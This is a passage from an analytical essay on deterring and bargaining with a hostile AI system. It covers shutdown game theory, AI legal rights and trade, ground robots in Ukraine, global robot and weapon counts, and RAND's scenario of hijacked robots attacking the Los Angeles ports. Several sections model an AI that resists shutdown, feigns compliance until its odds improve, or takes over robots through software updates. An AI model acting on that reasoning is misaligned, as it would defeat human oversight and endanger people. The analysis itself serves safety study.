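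Assurance against shutdown is also hard to provide, because many people could order one. If five companies and governments each had an independent 1% chance of shutting the system down at each step, the chance that at least one would do so at a given step would be about 5%. If one of them made a promise that the system fully believed, that chance would fall only to about 4%.

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) agree with the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig that trying to keep a general AI under control could cause the catastrophe people hope to prevent, because even a brief period in which each side can hurt the other could push them into war. They propose gradually reducing human control as an AI matures and negotiating with it. Part of their case uses the Berge equilibrium, in which each side chooses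 what is best for the other. This makes cooperation easy to sustain, but people would not need to deter a machine that chose what was best for them.

The extension supports a narrower version of their argument, that control backfires when it leaves a machine little to gain by complying. It does not support giving up force. If the machine were certain to win without loss, people could keep the peace only by making shutdown almost impossible.

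A machine may also comply only until its chance of winning improves. Saklakov assumes that delay never improves this chance, but suppose it is 0.4 now and will be 0.9 in 20 steps. With s at 0.01 and no cost of fighting, complying for those 20 steps and then fighting is worth about 76r, compared with 50r for complying permanently and 40r for fighting at once. Deterrence that works today may therefore only postpone the fight, which is the same problem that power shifts cause in bargaining.

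### Whether threats can deter a machine at all

These calculations depend on the machine weighing its losses and acting accordingly. Generous and colleagues doubt that a powerful rogue AI would do so in a way that people could exploit, and they mostly propose ways to find and stop one. They want an isolated computer for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions, and response teams with resources already in place. They also object to training AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour, which they liken to giving an adversary one's war plans.

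They also argue that retaliation deters human attackers only if they expect to be identified, and that AI may make it much harder to trace cyberattacks or slow-acting biological weapons to their source. The same reasoning applies to machines, since one that could hurt people anonymously would have little reason to worry about punishment, whatever it valued.

Copies and backups need not make the system much more willing to fight. They would let it continue after people destroyed the machines at the port, but they reduce what it loses from an ordinary shutdown as well as from a defeat. In the extension, let g be 0.99 and s be 0.01, with no cost of fighting. Suppose backups abroad would pursue the system's goal, and that this is worth 50r to it, half the value of working undisturbed forever. If the backups survive in either case, the system fights only when its chance of winning is at least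 about 0.52, almost the same as without them.

The result is very different if complying means handing over the backups. Complying is then worth about 50r, but the system would keep almost that much even if it fought and lost, so it would need less than a 2% chance of winning for fighting to be the better choice. People might therefore get such a system to halt its trucks but provoke a fight by demanding every copy, though the copies may be what worries them most.

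Some goals may not require the system to survive in any form. A system whose goal was a particular layout for the port might accept its own destruction if a successor, or people it had persuaded, would finish the work. Threatening to delete it would then give it little reason to yield.

The reply is that a threat only has to endanger what the system pursues, without causing anything like fear. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only aim is to discover prime numbers. It might not care about losing any particular copy of itself, but with fewer computer chips it would find fewer primes. They suggest that people could prepare to cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. The plan is modeled on Russia's "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear weapons even after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Losing those chips could harm an AI badly but people much less,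 because people do most of their everyday computing on other hardware. Even a moderate chance of losing the chips would make an attack less attractive.

Such a device would have to be very unlikely to go off by accident. A risk of accidental triggering would threaten a compliant AI as well, which would have the same effect as raising s.

The theorem by Turner and colleagues supports the case for deterrence. If nearly all goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown, a system with almost any goal has something to lose. Most ambitious goals also require computing power and energy, so people might find something to threaten without knowing exactly what the system wants. They would still have to make the system understand and believe the threat. They would also have to be able to reach the things it depends on, and that might be impossible once it had secured its own chips and power supply.

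### Giving the machine something to lose

Salib and Goldstein begin with a game that is gloomier than Saklakov's. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%, and the authorities will help if the old one resists. The company gets the benefit of the shutdown, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own aims. People's payoffs come first:

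| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, people get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. The AI faces the same choice, so each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on their order.

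Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein cite a similar point about capital punishment, which leaves no heavier penalty to deter further crimes.

A legal right not to be deleted would help in some cases. Suppose people can no longer delete the AI but still make it work mostly for them, so that they get 3,500 and it gets 1,500. The AI will obey, since fighting would bring it only 1,000. This works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and people keep more than 3,000, since they could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy both conditions. Any improvement in the AI's treatment also leaves people with less, so the AI has reason to expect them to take the right away.

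Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer rights that allow trade. Without a court, a buyer could take delivery and refuse to pay, so neither side would make a deal. In their example, each side gets 1 without trade and 3 from an honest exchange, and enforceable contracts reduce the payoff from cheating to 2. The port system could agree to unload ships in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. It would also need to own what it earned and be able to sue anyone who damaged it. Salib and Goldstein would not give it a right to privacy, to copy itself or to improve its own abilities, because they expect those rights to make people less safe.

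An attack on a peaceful partner still brings 5,000, but it ends all future trade. After 1,667 exchanges worth 3 each, both sides have more than they could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting in this calculation and mistakenly say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. With a discount factor g of 0.99 per exchange, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 today, so more exchanges can never bring the total to 5,000.

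The argument can still work if the two sides trade often enough. Seventeen such exchanges per step would be worth 5,100 to each side. In general, the gain per step must exceed (1 − g) times the prize from attacking. In this example, the required gain is 50. If the AI also faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, its required gain doubles to about 100, so trade works better alongside assurance than as a substitute for it.

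Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because each side does best to attack if it expects the other to. The game becomes a stag hunt, like the choice between total and limited war. Salib and Goldstein think the large gains from trade make cooperation the rational choice, but whether they do depends on the size of the gains. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. That threshold falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 17% if it is worth 10,000.

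Granting AI systems rights early could build confidence that people would cooperate later. People could make an AI work for nothing while it was too weak to resist, so paying it would be a costly sign that they meant to cooperate. The risk is that the rights would be hard to withdraw, although Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite against AI systems after a serious attack.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But all of this evidence concerns people,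 who could not replace their trading partners with copies of themselves, as an AI system might.

### Objections to trading with machines

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that can do everything better than people could still have reason to trade with them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in work. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour but charges $300, so Alice hires her. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

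This works only if the AI is short of something that people don't use up. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy might do better to take the electricity and let people starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If Alice learned to do her tax return in one minute, she would lose only about $17 of work by doing it herself, and would pay Betty no more than that. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to become more valuable as AI improves, because the AI's own time becomes worth more. But trade could become less valuable if the AI improved even faster at the jobs it had been paying people to do.

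A rich AI could also use its earnings to buy weapons, political influence or better hardware until it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. But that certainty comes from modeling the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which they chose partly because it is the hardest case. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful partner were 2,900 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the attacker would destroy things it needed, peace would be possible without new rights. Making the AI richer could then endanger that peace. Delay could also be disastrous if people might have won the earlier war but had no chance in the later one.

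To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. They would forbid an AI to buy weapons, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and might require it to record how it used its computing power. A court could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business. These penalties could deter an AI that owned property and expected to go on trading, because it would have something to lose other than its existence. Since buying weapons illegally may do no immediate harm, Salib and Goldstein would base the fine on how much the purchase helped the AI escape control.

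Fines also require an offender that the court can identify and force to pay. Salib and Goldstein treat the copies of an AI as a single actor, which is reasonable if the copies share goals and coordinate well. But copies that act together could also resist the court together, and if they act separately, a copy with no property could break the law without putting the others' savings at risk. People would still need enough force to impose losses on an AI that resisted, and Salib and Goldstein recommend increasing that force as AI becomes more capable. They accept that legal rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses and had no use for human work.

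## Robots in combat: observations from Ukraine

The formal models represent a machine's strength as its chance of winning. The war in Ukraine gives some idea of what that chance depends on. Both armies use ground robots, unmanned vehicles on wheels, tracks or legs that people usually steer remotely. The robots mostly carry supplies, but they also collect the wounded and sometimes attack. A few soldiers have surrendered to them.

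Almost all the figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to present its robots favourably. According to Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*, Ukraine's leaders want to show Western partners that an outnumbered army can keep fighting, and they hope to sell the machines abroad or trade them for weapons.

### Soldiers who surrendered to robots

In the summer of 2025, after Ukrainian infantry had twice failed to take a Russian position in the Kharkiv region, a unit called NC13 sent robots. NV's *Первый в мире штурм беспилотниками* gives the account of the Third Army Corps, to which the unit belongs. Four small vehicles each carried 30 kg of explosives. The first blew up the entrance to a dugout, and the second blocked it. The surviving Russians wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering and showed it to the cameras. Aerial drones then led two prisoners to the Ukrainian lines. Twenty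 minutes later, infantry occupied the position without firing a shot.

On 13 April 2026, President Zelensky announced that unmanned machines alone had taken an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war". He gave no exact details of the place or scale, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026). He was describing the 2025 surrender, though some readers took it for a new event and Zee News' *When robots went to war* connected it with an operation in the snow. The corps confirmed that it was the 2025 surrender two days after the speech, according to NV. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, also dates the operation to "last summer", as Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko report in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN article from April 2026. The brigade first announced the operation on 9 July 2025, and Hubina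 (2025) covered it that day in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*.

Zelensky's description fits the surrender better than the capture, since infantry had to walk in and occupy the position. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, told The Moscow Times that the position was probably small and secondary. The surrender was new in 2025, but attacking without infantry was not. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones* describes an earlier attack near the village of Lyptsi, made public in December 2024, in which dozens of unmanned machines destroyed Russian positions.

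The surrender is a small example of compellence. The first explosion showed that the operators were able and willing to kill, and the second robot could still do the same harm. The Russians also had to believe that surrendering would save them. They could believe this because the robots were operated by people in an army that takes prisoners. An AI system acting for itself would have no record of taking prisoners, and soldiers might doubt that it would spare them.

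The Russians could threaten little in return beyond destroying the robot, because its operator sat miles behind the front. Schelling worried about this asymmetry with unmanned vehicles, but in this case a human still decided what the vehicle did.

There is at least one other reported case. According to Press.lv's *Зеленский* (2026), the Ukrainian manufacturer Devdroid says that one of its armed robots captured three Russian soldiers in January 2026. The two episodes, which involve five prisoners in total, don't show how often such threats work, because armies have reason to publicise surrenders but not the occasions when soldiers kept fighting or ran away.

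Ukraine has also used robots for brute force, killing soldiers without offering them a choice. Andrii Kopach, a Ukrainian company commander, described one such attack to Deccan Herald. In late February 2026, Russian soldiers were using a school in Kupiansk to store ammunition and launch drones, and had hung nets over the windows to keep Ukrainian drones out. Several robots set out at night in a snowstorm. One fired rockets to force the soldiers away from the windows, and two others drove into or close to the building and exploded, setting off the ammunition. The school collapsed on at least nine soldiers. One crawled out, and an aerial drone killed him.

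### Mostly supply runs

Zelensky also said in April that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) lists the defence ministry's monthly figures, which give a slightly higher total of 24,543 for January to March. The robots carried out over 25,000 missions in August alone and 31,398 in October, more than four times as many as in January. Monthly growth slowed from 26% in August to 10% in October.

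The ministry's counts cover supply and evacuation missions by robots, including 9,072 in March. Deccan Herald attributes more than 9,000 missions that month to robots carrying explosives, machine guns or other weapons, but the article has almost certainly mislabelled the ministry's figure.

Assaults are much rarer than supply and evacuation missions. *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the number of assaults in the dozens. The ministry counted about 111,000 supply and evacuation missions in the first eight months of 2026, so even 100 assaults would be one for every 1,100 of those. Other kinds of combat are more common. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that the unit runs operations virtually every day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.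 In one operation, robots hauled bombs onto a Russian supply bridge and blew it up.

The ministry's totals don't separate supply from evacuation, but other figures allow a rough estimate of the split. The Third Army Corps says its robots have moved about 3,300 tonnes in 15,700 missions, according to London Business News' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines*. That is about 210 kg per mission. Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* reports that Ukraine's National Guard has delivered nearly 6,200 tonnes and evacuated 499 people, some of them dead. At 210 kg per trip, the cargo would take about 29,500 trips, so evacuations would make up less than 2% of the total. The guard's figures include aerial drones, which generally carry less, so the true share may be lower.

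This is compatible with the corps' claim that unmanned systems perform 90% of its frontline evacuations, because robots can do most of the evacuations even if evacuation is a small part of their work.

The mission counts are also biased. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) explains that the military logs each successful mission and gives the unit points, which it can exchange for equipment. This encourages units to log every success, so some of the growth could come from better record-keeping. Failed missions don't earn points, so we can't tell from the totals how many robots never arrived. Zelensky's claim that the 22,000 missions saved lives 22,000 times also overstates the benefit, since a soldier making the same trip would often have survived.

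Still, the growth is too large to be mostly paperwork, and Ukraine has an obvious reason for it. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that frontline units often have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 km of front. Aerial drones make it deadly to drive a truck there, so a robot that delivers ammunition may do more to hold the line than one that attacks.

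### The robot that held off an advance for 45 days

Late in 2025, the Third Army Corps said that a single robot with a machine gun had held off a Russian advance for 45 days. According to Kottasová and colleagues, the robot needed only light maintenance and a battery recharge every two days. That is about 22 recharges, and for each one either the robot had to leave its post or somebody had to bring power to it.

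The case seems exceptional. Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy finds and destroys them. If a robot had a 10% chance of destruction each day, it would survive 45 days less than 1% of the time. This one must have been unusually well placed, lucky, or both. The corps also had many robots to choose from when it decided which story to tell.

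Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told CNN that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared using them alone to using tanks without infantry. The 45-day robot is some evidence against his view, because keeping an enemy out for six weeks is a large part of holding ground. But a gun that covers an approach can't search a cellar or retake a trench that the enemy has entered. Deccan Herald notes that soldiers also have to follow the robots to hold what they clear, or at least to change their batteries.

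For people facing a hostile AI system, the robot's charging schedule probably matters more than the 45 days. Suppose the system at the port posted armed robots like this one at the gates. An army that kept them from recharging would disable them in about two days, without having to threaten anything. But it would also have to cut the port's own power supply, which might be much harder than keeping a battery from reaching a field.

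### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

Almost everything known about the largest reported robot assault comes from the Russian side, which claims to have won. On 1 November 2026, the pro-Russian blogger Yuri Podolyaka circulated footage of Ukrainian robots attacking near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. A Russian military channel added details on 5 November, and a Ukrainian website dated the clash to 28 October. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) traces these reports and notes that Ukraine's command had not publicly confirmed the assault by 6 November.

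According to the Russian channel, the Third Army Corps sent 28 robots with three kinds of weapon:

| Robots | Weapon | Probable purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Two single-shot AT4 anti-tank launchers each | Destroy light fortifications and vehicles |
| 2 | Mk 19 automatic grenade launcher | Keep the defenders under cover |
| 8 | Explosive charge | Drive into the trenches and explode |

The robots' purposes come from 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* and resemble the roles in an ordinary infantry assault. The grenade launchers have a range of up to 2,200 metres, so they could have stayed back while the others advanced. The 18 robots with anti-tank weapons had 36 shots between them. The last eight robots would then have done the work of soldiers entering a trench, but would have had to destroy themselves to do it.

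The plan failed during the approach. Russian reconnaissance reportedly spotted the robots, and Russian operators attacked them with aerial drones that dropped munitions and with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using an onboard camera. Russian sources also say the robots had no air cover, according to Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie*. Pro-Russian accounts put the losses at 28, which would be all of the robots.

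That figure is somewhat suspect because it comes from the winning side and is the highest possible. 24 Канал reports that no Ukrainian infantry took part and that Ukraine therefore lost nobody, but Defence24 leaves open whether infantry and aerial drones were involved. The two outlets also name different Russian divisions as the target.

The same corps reported much better results a few weeks earlier, in an offensive it called Operation Vivaldi. TechRadar's *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots* (2026) reports that heavy drones dropped ground robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines, where nobody expected a ground attack. Ukrainian jamming also reportedly disrupted more than 20,000 Russian drone missions during the wider campaign. If the robots near Lyman really had no such protection, their defeat shows how vulnerable ground robots are on their own, but not how they would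 fare alongside other forces.

Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the attack's defeat will not matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. It is hard to imagine an army taking the loss of 28 soldiers in one attack as calmly. Losses that a factory can replace have little value as punishment, but they can still work as denial, because a commander who expects aerial drones to stop every such assault has no reason to order another.

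Losing robots weakens an army more when it depends on them. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that its strikes on these robots have forced Russia to put troops and armoured vehicles back into supply runs. Those troops then face the danger that the robots were meant to spare them. An AI system that had only robots could not fall back on soldiers, so losing its supply vehicles might weaken it more.

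The number in that claim is doubtful, though. The Ukrainian General Staff's own tally stood at 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022, fewer than the 4,000 that Ukraine says it hit in 2026 alone. Robots that survived a hit may account for part of the gap.

### Jamming, terrain and repairs

A person who steers a robot by radio must be able to send commands and receive video. An enemy can jam either signal. Hills and vegetation can also block them, which is a greater problem for ground vehicles than for aircraft. Operators can relay the signals, as they did at the Kupiansk school from a city far from the front. They can also steer through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. 24 Канал considers either such cables or some use of AI essential for expanding robot assaults.

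Steering is difficult even with a clear signal. The robot's camera is close to the ground, so the operator sees little ahead and often relies on a second view from an aerial drone. Defence24 notes that an attack with dozens of robots also requires more communication and coordination, which helps explain why the robots that reach their targets tend to work in small groups. In May 2026, according to 24 Канал, a Ukrainian brigade succeeded in a local assault with three robots, one of which distracted the Russians while another carried 300 kg of explosives to their shelter.

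Ground robots also struggle with physical obstacles and can't clear a building or trench as infantry can, according to The Jerusalem Post. They are slower and easier to see than small aerial drones. Adevărul describes a robot that evacuated a badly wounded soldier from an occupied settlement in November 2025. The robot, which had a top speed of 29 km/h, took almost six hours to cover 64 km. A drone attacked it on the way back, and the soldier survived because he was in an armoured capsule.

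The robots do have advantages over aircraft. They can carry far heavier loads, work in bad weather, run longer on a battery and provide a steadier platform for a gun. In July 2026, a Ukrainian assault regiment attacked Russian positions with robots carrying heavy machine guns, and its soldiers say all the robots returned to base. Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră* reports that the Russians under fire described a machine gun over the radio without realising a robot was firing it.

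NC13 needs mechanics to prepare its robots in a workshop near the front and operators to steer them from a command centre. Its parent corps wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. That would take many soldiers out of danger, but some of the work would move to the workshop and the command centre. An enemy can still try to attack or threaten the people there, even though it can't frighten the robots.

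### Trials of a humanoid robot

A robot with legs and hands might be able to climb stairs and enter trenches, which wheeled robots can't do well. Foundation Future Industries, the American maker of the Phantom MK-1 humanoid robot, has been testing humanoids in Ukraine. Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war* (2026) reports that the company thinks AI-powered humanoids may become weapons by 2027.

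This forecast comes from a company with robots to sell, and a trial in a country at war is different from use in combat. A humanoid would need to carry a useful load while balancing on uneven ground, have enough battery life to reach a position and carry out a task there, and have joints that kept working in rain and mud. It would also have to compete with Ukraine's wheeled robots, which deliver hundreds of kilograms of cargo or explosives and need no power to stay upright.

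Humanoid robots could be more useful to an AI system than to an army. Ukraine has people who can change a battery or replace a wheel, and it mainly wants machines to take over dangerous trips. An AI system without human helpers would also need machines for repairs. A robot with hands could use tools and buildings designed for people, and it could be valuable for repairs long before it was useful in combat.

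### How much the robots decide for themselves

People currently control Ukraine's ground robots from a safe distance, according to Press.lv. Some of the robots have software that does part of the work. The robot that Devdroid credits with capturing three prisoners can detect, lock on to and track targets by itself. Tracking a target is a much more limited ability than deciding whether to shoot at it or accept its surrender.

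Reports sometimes make the robots sound more independent than they are. 24 Канал writes that the robots dropped behind Russian lines during Operation Vivaldi moved to their targets autonomously. But London Business News reports that Ukrainian operators called these missions a "safari" and described them as just driving around, which suggests that people were steering. Volodymyr Dehtyarov, an officer in Ukraine's National Guard, told Deccan Herald that the technology was not fundamentally new and that success depended on how well the commander, staff and operators were trained.

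Zinkevych, perhaps the commander with the most experience of robot assaults, wants many more robots but doubts that fully autonomous ones belong on the battlefield. He told CNN that a human must always make the final decision, because a machine might malfunction or fail to distinguish friend from foe. He is therefore unwilling to test an assault run by the robots themselves. The war in Ukraine can show what robots can physically do, but it provides almost no evidence about how an AI system would fight or respond to a threat.

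AI might remove some of the limits on combat robots but not others. A robot that steered itself would not need a radio link to an operator, so jamming would do much less to stop it. One AI system might also coordinate 28 vehicles better than a room full of human operators. But the robots would still run out of power, get stuck and break down, and aerial drones could still destroy them. The system would need other machines to charge and repair them, or people it could pay or threaten to do the work.

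## How many robots exist and how they compare with state arsenals

The robots fighting in Ukraine are a tiny share of the world's robots, most of which clean floors or work in factories. An AI system that turned on people would have to start with whatever machines it could take over. Its strength would depend on how many there are, what they can do, and who keeps them running.

### Counting robots and weapons

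Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses the standard definition of an industrial robot, which is a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement. Most are arms that weld, lift or assemble from a fixed position.

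Most mobile robots are household appliances. Industrial Meeting's *Professional service robot sales reached 200000 units in 2024* puts consumer robot sales at close to 20 million in 2024, mainly for chores such as cleaning floors and mowing lawns. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, about 117,000 of them for transport and logistics.

Humanoid robots are far rarer, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. The research firm Interact Analysis estimates that manufacturers built more than 20,000 in 2025, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026). The federation counted only about 7,000 sales that year, excluding consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Estimates for the first half of 2026 also disagree.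 ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one of 19,100 for the whole world and another of more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 for the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of the humanoids built in 2025 had gone into real-world use, mostly in small trials. Many of the rest went to researchers, companies collecting training data, or entertainment.

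Driverless taxis are also few. DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元* (2026) counts nearly 6,000 in the United States and more than 6,700 in China. Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα* gives the International Energy Agency's worldwide figure of about 8,000, which is probably older. Ordinary cars may matter more. The agency says that about half of the new cars in 2025 had systems that accelerate, brake and steer while the driver supervises. That is tens of millions of cars.

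There is no reliable worldwide count of drones. Ukraine's government says the country made about 2 million in 2024, many of them designed for a single flight. Owners in the United States have registered roughly 800,000.

States have far fewer nuclear weapons than the world has robots, but the weapons are much more destructive. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* puts the number on high alert at 2,100 to 2,200. SIPRI (2026) finds that states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons, after decades of efforts to reduce their importance.

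By rough estimates, the world's armed forces have 15,000 combat aircraft and 20 million people on active duty. About 60,000 humanoid robots have been built since the start of 2025. If all of them still worked, there would be one for every 300 or so people on active duty.

### What each machine can do

The figures below are approximate and describe typical models. The aircraft is an American F-35A and the missile an American Minuteman III.

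| Machine | Range | Payload | Endurance | Supply needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | Several km on one charge | About 20 kg | 2 to 5 hours | Charging, spare joints, technicians |
| Small attack drone | 5 to 20 km | 1 to 3 kg | 10 to 30 minutes | Charged battery, pilot or onboard software, a new drone after each strike |
| Artillery piece (155 mm) | 24 to 40 km | Shells of about 45 kg | Days, while shells and barrels last | Crew, truckloads of shells, new barrels |
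| Combat aircraft | About 1,000 km out and back | Up to 8 tonnes | A few hours without refuelling | Pilot, fuel, runway, mechanics, spare parts |
| Nuclear missile | More than 9,600 km | One warhead equal to about 300,000 tonnes of TNT | About 30 minutes in flight, after years in a silo | Launch crew, power, communications, maintenance |

It would take 100 million drones with 3 kg of explosive each to equal the energy of that warhead. But energy is a poor measure of a weapon's usefulness. Someone with a hundred drones can destroy a hundred particular trucks and leave the town around them standing, which nobody can do with a nuclear missile. If people were trying to recover a port from an AI system, drones would probably be more useful to both sides than nuclear missiles.

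Missiles and humanoid robots also differ in how long they can stay ready. A missile can remain a threat in its silo for years, whereas a humanoid has to recharge within hours. An AI system that relied on humanoids would therefore need to secure a power supply before it could use them to hold anything else.

### Why large numbers mislead

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) observe that the world's robots far outnumber the US government's civilian and military employees. They conclude that the robots operating in the United States will vastly outnumber the officials responsible for protecting people from them. The comparison is a poor guide to who would win a fight, because the robot total includes drones, driverless cars and warehouse robots that move goods, and many government employees are armed.

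Robots are also scattered. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has about 4,000 cars. They are spread over 15 cities, an average of about 270 per city. The cars in Los Angeles could drive to the harbour, but the ones in other states would have to recharge on the way. Most humanoids are in China and could not get to California unless somebody shipped them.

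Nearly all robots depend on people. Waymo needs depot staff to charge and maintain its cars, and remote operators to help when a car gets into difficulty, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. Manufacturing also still depends on people, with 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees worldwide, or about 66 employees per robot. Even South Korea, which has the most robots per employee, has about nine employees per robot. Most robots would stop within days, without any use of force, if the staff of the factories and power stations went home.

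However, an attacker who broke into a few companies could gain access to much of the world's supply of robotaxis and humanoids, even though the machines are far apart. Waymo runs about two thirds of the robotaxis in the United States. Two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, shipped about 55% of the world's humanoids in the third quarter of 2026.

### One software update away

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving a hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

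A robot's digital parts can be hacked, and many robots of one type share the same flaws, so an attacker who found a flaw could send new instructions to all of them. Ordinary malicious software might make the robots stop or crash, but an AGI could give each one a task and let it work out how to do it. Vermeer and colleagues compare the robots to a treacherous employee, because they would already be in homes, warehouses and streets, past any guards meant to keep attackers out.

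A software update can't change a robot's body, though. A hijacked welding arm can injure the person next to it but can't leave the factory. The warning applies best to machines that move freely and are already dangerous, above all cars. Many new cars can steer themselves under supervision. They may drive poorly without it, but causing a collision takes less skill than avoiding one.

In the most detailed scenario, hijacked robots attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Drones, ground vehicles and other robots deliver explosives to the area's hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks. Driverless cars block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railways. The explosions, fires and chemicals endanger the million people who live or work nearby. The attack disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity and damages a significant part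 of its petroleum refining and distribution. Repairs take longer than they once would have because robots have replaced many of the people who knew how to make them.

Vermeer and colleagues don't explain where the explosives come from or who loads them. Obtaining and loading them may be the hardest part for an AI system without human helpers, although burning fuel would do much of the damage once a few tanks were alight. The attack relies on surprise. Afterwards people would ground drones, disconnect chargers and shoot at driverless cars, so the same fleet could hardly do it twice. Robots capable of this attack may still be unable to hold the port against an army, but threatening it might be enough to get an AI system what it wanted.

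The paper also sorts threats by who is behind them and how much harm they do. In condensed form:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Threats to leaders, officials and their families | Sustained campaign | Insurgency | General war |
| Organised group | Threats to rival groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
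| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

All three attackers in the table are people who use AGI and robots. The table has no row for an AI system acting for itself, although the text says a misaligned AGI could coordinate attacks on the largest scale. Such a system would be about as skilled as a hostile state, but it might have to rely entirely on stolen machines.

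### RAND's remedies

Vermeer and colleagues propose making robots safer mainly by making them more specialised. Each robot would have only the strength, sensors and computing power its job requires, and would have hands only if it had to handle things. They point out that a hacked Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. A robot without much computing power also couldn't run a large AI model by itself.

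A robot could take orders by radio from a model running elsewhere. The paper suggests that governments could ban robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, and allow software updates only through a cable at an approved charging station. Nobody could then reprogram a robot while it was working. But if an attacker had broken into the manufacturer's systems, the charging stations might deliver a harmful update, which would reach every robot that charges daily within a day. A waiting period before each update is released would help more, because engineers could test it on a few robots first.

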